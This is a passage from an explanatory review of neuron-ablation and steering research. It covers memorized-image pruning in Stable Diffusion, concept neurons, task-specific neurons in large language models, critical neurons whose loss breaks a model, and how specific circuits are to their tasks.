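| None | 98% | – |
| Removing the neurons found by NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Removing the weights found by Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Retraining the whole model against copying | – | 2% |

A long enough search could produce almost any image, whether or not the model had memorized it. The researchers therefore kept the search short and tested it on images the model had not memorized, of which it reproduced at most 2 percent. The high rates in the table thus show that the memorized images were still in the model. Pruning also failed to remove memorized images from a later version, Stable Diffusion v2.0.

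Kowalczuk and colleagues then examined 100 inputs that all produced the same memorized image. The activations differed about as much among these inputs as among prompts for 100 different memorized images. The methods also chose different neurons or weights to remove depending on the input. With Wanda, the selections for two inputs overlapped by less than 60 percent in most layers, and with NeMo they overlapped by about 60 percent in the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons.

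Both studies can be right about what they measured. The few neurons are necessary for copying an image from its original prompt, but the model can produce the same image in other ways without them. The inputs from the search are not ordinary prompts, so the challenge is little evidence of how often copying would happen in normal use. It does refute the 2024 study's stronger claim that removing the neurons would permanently solve the problem.

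### Concept neurons for styles and objects

The term "concept neurons" can be misleading in research on diffusion models. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used it for individual weights in the attention layers, not for units. They looked for weights that, if moved closer to zero, would help the model draw a particular subject, such as a specific cat. Switching these weights off added the subject to new pictures rather than removing it, and switching off the sets for a cat and a wooden pot made both appear.

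Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, also define concept neurons as individual weights, but they wanted to erase concepts. They looked for weights that strongly affect how well an image matches its prompt, then tested whether switching them off was enough to erase a concept. Deactivating 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" stopped Stable Diffusion v1.5 from painting in that style, but also worsened its pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man. The model still drew dogs after 14 neurons for "dog" were deactivated.

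Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also served other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the network. Both are plausible, but the evidence is example images, with no count of how often the style or the dogs survived. The number of concept neurons also depends on a threshold that the researchers set. In one test, a loose threshold gave 34 neurons and a strict one gave 7, so 14 neurons are unlikely to be all the ones that help draw a dog.

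The dogs may also have survived because of how Mansi and colleagues chose the weights. They used the slope, meaning how fast the match between prompt and image changes as a weight changes. As with units, the slope alone is not enough, because switching off a weight that is already close to zero can make almost no difference even if its slope is steep. Liu and colleagues multiplied the slope by the weight's value, which may be partly why switching off their weights had the intended effect.

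## Do the same explanations hold for language models?

A language model is both a generator and a classifier. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, much as an image classifier scores its classes. After removing a unit, an experimenter can check whether the right token still scores highest and also read the text the model generates. If the two results conflict, the difference between generative and discriminative networks can't explain why, because both results come from the same network.

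Language models also have far more units than the image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons. Removing one neuron among so many will rarely change an average, and Mishra found that the typical effect was smaller than rounding noise.

### What replaces overall and class accuracy

The counterpart of overall accuracy is the average loss over a large body of text, which researchers usually report as perplexity:

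$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A local failure can be even harder to see in perplexity than in overall accuracy. Suppose one token in 10,000 names a state capital, and an ablation raises the loss on those tokens by 5.0. The right name then has less than a hundredth of its former probability. But the average loss rises by only 0.0005, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.005.

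The counterpart of class accuracy in a language model is performance on something narrow, such as one task, one sense of an ambiguous word, or one position in a sentence. This comparison is looser than it is for images, because Zhou and colleagues could test all 365 classes in Places, but nobody can list everything a language model does. A finding of "no damage elsewhere" therefore covers only the other tasks in the test.

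### Neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physics

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of this kind. It covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 families, and 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

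Every problem came in two versions with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much the answer depended on the difference between the versions:

$$\text{attribution}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on the original version, $a'_j$ is its activation on the other version, and *m* is the lead of the original answer over the other one. This is the first-order effect again, with $a'_j$ as the replacement value where an ordinary ablation would use zero or the average. They kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model.

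Then, while the model worked on a different task, they gave each of those neurons the value it would have had on the other version of the same problem. The first two columns of figures give the average loss of accuracy from this swap, in points. The last two come from a check on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in which they set the neurons to zero instead.

| Domain the neurons came from | Swap: other tasks in that domain | Swap: other domains | Zero: other tasks in that domain | Zero: other domains |
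|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The neuron's value still depends on the input after the swap, so the swap is not strictly an ablation. Besides removing information, it supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which is why the losses in the first column are so large. Zeroing the language neurons still did about 12 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, but the damage was less than half as large as with the swap. For social reasoning, the difference between the domains in the six-model swap was not statistically significant.

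The small losses in other domains may also understate how much those domains depend on the neurons. A neuron that helps the model read any sentence would have nearly the same activation on "86 + 15" as on "86 + 16", so swapping its value would change almost nothing, even if arithmetic depended on it. Zeroing avoids this problem, and zeroing the language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points, so the separation seems real, at least in that one model.

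Some of the separation could come from the wording of the problems. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. But the prompts alone don't guarantee separation. When Han and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, a small model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly.

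As in the ski resort experiment, the researchers chose units for their effect rather than their selectivity, and the damage stayed mostly within one behavior or its close relatives. But the language-model result involves more than a thousand neurons at a time. When Han and colleagues widened the selection in Qwen2.5-32B from the top 0.1 percent to the top 5 percent, the swap lowered performance on other tasks in the same domain by 43.0 points, but also lowered performance in other domains by 16.6 points.

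### A neuron for naming capitals

A single neuron can also have a visible effect if the experimenter looks in the right place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

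They then took the "say a capital" neuron with the largest estimated effect and varied its strength on all 50 questions. In a majority of them, varying this one neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. For example, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", as one would expect if it had completed the first step of the reasoning and skipped the second.

In steering, the experimenter multiplies a neuron's activation by a number $\alpha$, so 1 leaves it unchanged, 2 doubles it and 0 zeroes it. Unlike ablation, steering shows what the neuron can make the model do, and an extreme setting can change the answer even if the model hardly depends on the neuron. If a neuron contributes 1.0 to an answer's lead of 3.0, zeroing it leaves a lead of 2.0 and the same answer. Multiplying its activation by −4 turns the contribution into −4.0 and the lead into −2.0, so the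 answer changes.

Arora and colleagues used multipliers as low as −4 when they steered whole groups of neurons, but only between 0 and 2 for the single neuron. If suppressing the neuron steadily weakens the capital as an answer, no multiplier in that range should flip more answers than zero, so the result probably shows that ablating one neuron has a clear effect on one kind of question. But it covers only 50 similar questions and one neuron chosen for its effect. The "say a capital" group also contains other neurons, and the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute.

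One neuron was enough here, but the model had to lose six before it stopped following "an" with a vowel. One possible reason is that the original answer had only a narrow lead. The name of the state is a strong competitor in a question about states, so a modest push could change the answer. Grammar seems to need more neurons, even in the same family of models. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were close to both necessary and sufficient for making verbs agree with their subjects.

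### Do selective neurons matter more than others?

Researchers chose the capital neuron and the neurons in the modular study by their estimated effects. Two other studies from 2026 first measured selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues did, and then measured the damage from removal.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations for the two senses, divided by the spread of its activations:

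$$\text{sense selectivity} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

Neurons that scored above 2 counted as sense-selective. Active neurons that scored below 0.5 counted as sense-blind, meaning they respond to the word regardless of its sense. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons in every layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective.

To remove a group of neurons, the researchers set it to its average activation at the position of the ambiguous word, in all layers at once. The groups were the same size. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much as removing sense-blind or random ones, measured by KL divergence. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The effects were tiny, with KL divergences between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

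The smaller ratio has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may have more neurons that can supply the sense of a word, so losing the most selective ones matters less. Or the test may have been weaker, since removing about 50 neurons takes away a much smaller share of a layer of 20,000 than of a layer of 3,000.

Measuring each sense of a word separately is more informative. The table shows how GPT-2's perplexity changed on sentences with each sense of 53 words after the removal of 142 neurons.

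| Neurons removed | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result is clear for sense B but less so for sense A, because removing random neurons shifted perplexity on the same sentences by 0.64 in the other direction, more than the 0.55 shift from removing the selective neurons. A separate test on new sentences supports the overall finding. The intact model preferred words that fit the right sense 73 percent of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point.

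Some of the neurons counted as selective probably passed the threshold by chance. Ait Hou and Hwa had 5 to 15 sentences for each sense, about 10 on average. If activations follow a bell curve, chance would push only about 0.03 percent of neurons past the threshold with ten sentences per sense, but about 1.3 percent with five, which is more than the share that passed. These neurons would dilute the effect of the truly selective ones, so the study may understate how much sense-selective neurons matter for words with few examples.

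Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, report a case where the average score and the score for one type of question point in opposite directions. They trained four small language models, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, and had them answer questions about a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" Each correct answer has a role in the sentence, such as the agent (who did it) or the time (when it happened). They looked for the neurons whose activity best separated the roles, removed the ones for a single role, and compared scores for that role with scores for all questions.

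In the largest model, removing the time neurons lowered the score on time questions by 4.9 points but raised the overall score by 1.0. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these neurons help with time but interfere with more common roles. The overall score could rise because only 8.2 percent of the questions were about time. Losing 4.9 points on those questions lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points, which a gain of about 1.5 points on the rest outweighs.

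However, these percentages represent only a few answers. They are all consistent with a test of 500 questions, 41 of them about time. A loss of 4.9 points would then be two answers, from five right to three, and the overall gain would be five answers. The results also come from one training run per model and role, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, and two answers could easily change from one run to the next.

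Removing the agent neurons had a larger and stranger effect. It lowered the agent score by 2.9 points in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4 points, or about 15 answers out of 104, in the largest. The effect also weakened with model size in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and compared the neurons with random ones. This weakening is better supported than the time result.

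Both studies removed neurons before training was finished. Griffiths and Musolesi zeroed the neurons and then trained the model to answer the questions, so it could learn to rely on other neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their classifiers without the sentiment neuron. In both cases, a small drop in performance shows only that the model could learn to do the task without those neurons.

### Neurons whose loss damages everything

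At the other extreme, removing a few neurons can destroy a language model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raises perplexity at least tenfold. They added noise to each model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until the model broke.

Removing three units was enough to raise perplexity from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B, and from about 10 to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in Gemma-7B. Gemma has roughly 256,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged model gave the correct tokens far less probability, on average, than random guessing would. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after such removals, including tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

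The damage depended on losing the whole set. Llama-3.2-3B had four of these critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 13.5:

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Any one | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 386,563 |

Removing units one at a time would have revealed almost nothing, as with the neurons behind "an", but here the whole model fails rather than just its use of one grammar rule.

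Most of the critical neurons are outputs of a layer's final step, which turns the activations of the layer's hidden neurons into a shorter list of numbers and adds them to the running total. They are therefore not hidden neurons in the sense used for the other experiments. Hidden neurons seem to be less critical. When Qin and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons from the earlier steps of these layers, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose to about 498, while the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B rose only from 18 to 43.

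A collapse like this doesn't show that the neurons are selective. Suppose that removing neuron P lowers the score on arithmetic by 40 points and doesn't affect nine other tasks, while removing neuron Q lowers the score on all ten tasks by 40 points. The two neurons look the same if we test only arithmetic. If we average over the ten tasks, Q stands out because its average drop is larger, even though its effect is less specific.

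Q also doesn't have to respond to anything in particular. It may only supply a constant that later layers depend on, like the neurons that Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3-0.6B. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons with text from news, biographies and Wikipedia, and in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish. This makes it unlikely that the neurons serve one topic, although the researchers didn't measure selectivity itself.

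One population of neurons is more puzzling because it is both selective and important to the model in general. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied these "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in separately trained models. They ran the same text through two models and kept pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match by activation correlation. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60 percent.

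Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed unselective. The researchers measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's outgoing weights favor a few tokens over the rest. This measure is based on what the neuron promotes, while the class selectivity index is based on what activates it. One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded so reliably to JavaScript that the researchers could use it to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly.

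Dravid and colleagues also report that ablating the Rosetta population sharply degrades the model's performance. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Morcos and colleagues found. A large set of neurons may include some for JavaScript, some for mathematics and some for common phrases. Each could matter only to its own kind of text, and removing them all would still damage most of what the model does. The neurons might also be important for some other reason, such as being more active than average. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to remove the JavaScript neuron alone and compare the damage on JavaScript with the damage on everything else.

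### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Researchers often call a group of units that supports a behavior a circuit, and they usually test it by removing it and seeing whether the behavior fails. That test isn't enough, because the same removal might break everything, as neuron Q shows. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this wider damage in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, a multiple-choice task about colors, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

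For each example, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and the blocks of neurons in each layer) and separately for single neurons, and estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

They then zeroed each circuit and tested the model on new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task *A* loses when they remove the circuit for task *B*, the specificity gap for *A* is

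$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit harms the task no more than removing another task's circuit does. The table also shows reuse, or how much of a typical example's list the task circuit covers.

| Units | Method | Reuse across examples (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
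| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components were important to their tasks but barely specific to them. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing the addition circuit harmed other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did, probably because the circuits shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were blocks of neurons. Each block has 8,192 neurons, so removing one is a very large group ablation that includes any specialized neurons in the block.

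Circuits made of neurons were much more specific. This agrees with the results of Han and colleagues, who used larger models, other tasks and mostly a different kind of intervention. The one clear exception was the neuron circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Removing it left accuracy on that task unchanged, which might mean that attention heads do most of the computation for this task, or that other neurons can take over.

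The low reuse is harder to interpret. A task's neuron circuit covered only about 4 percent of the neurons that seemed to matter on a typical example. Different examples may really depend on different neurons, as we would expect for science questions, where one may be about volcanoes and the next about cells. Redundancy would also let several groups of neurons support the same answer. But part of the variation must come from the estimates, since EAP-IG and RelP often produced different circuits for the same task. Of the neurons that appeared in at least one method's circuit, only 16 percent on average appeared in both. Removing a neuron circuit can therefore be good evidence that a model relies on those neurons for a task, even though the other method would have given a quite different list.
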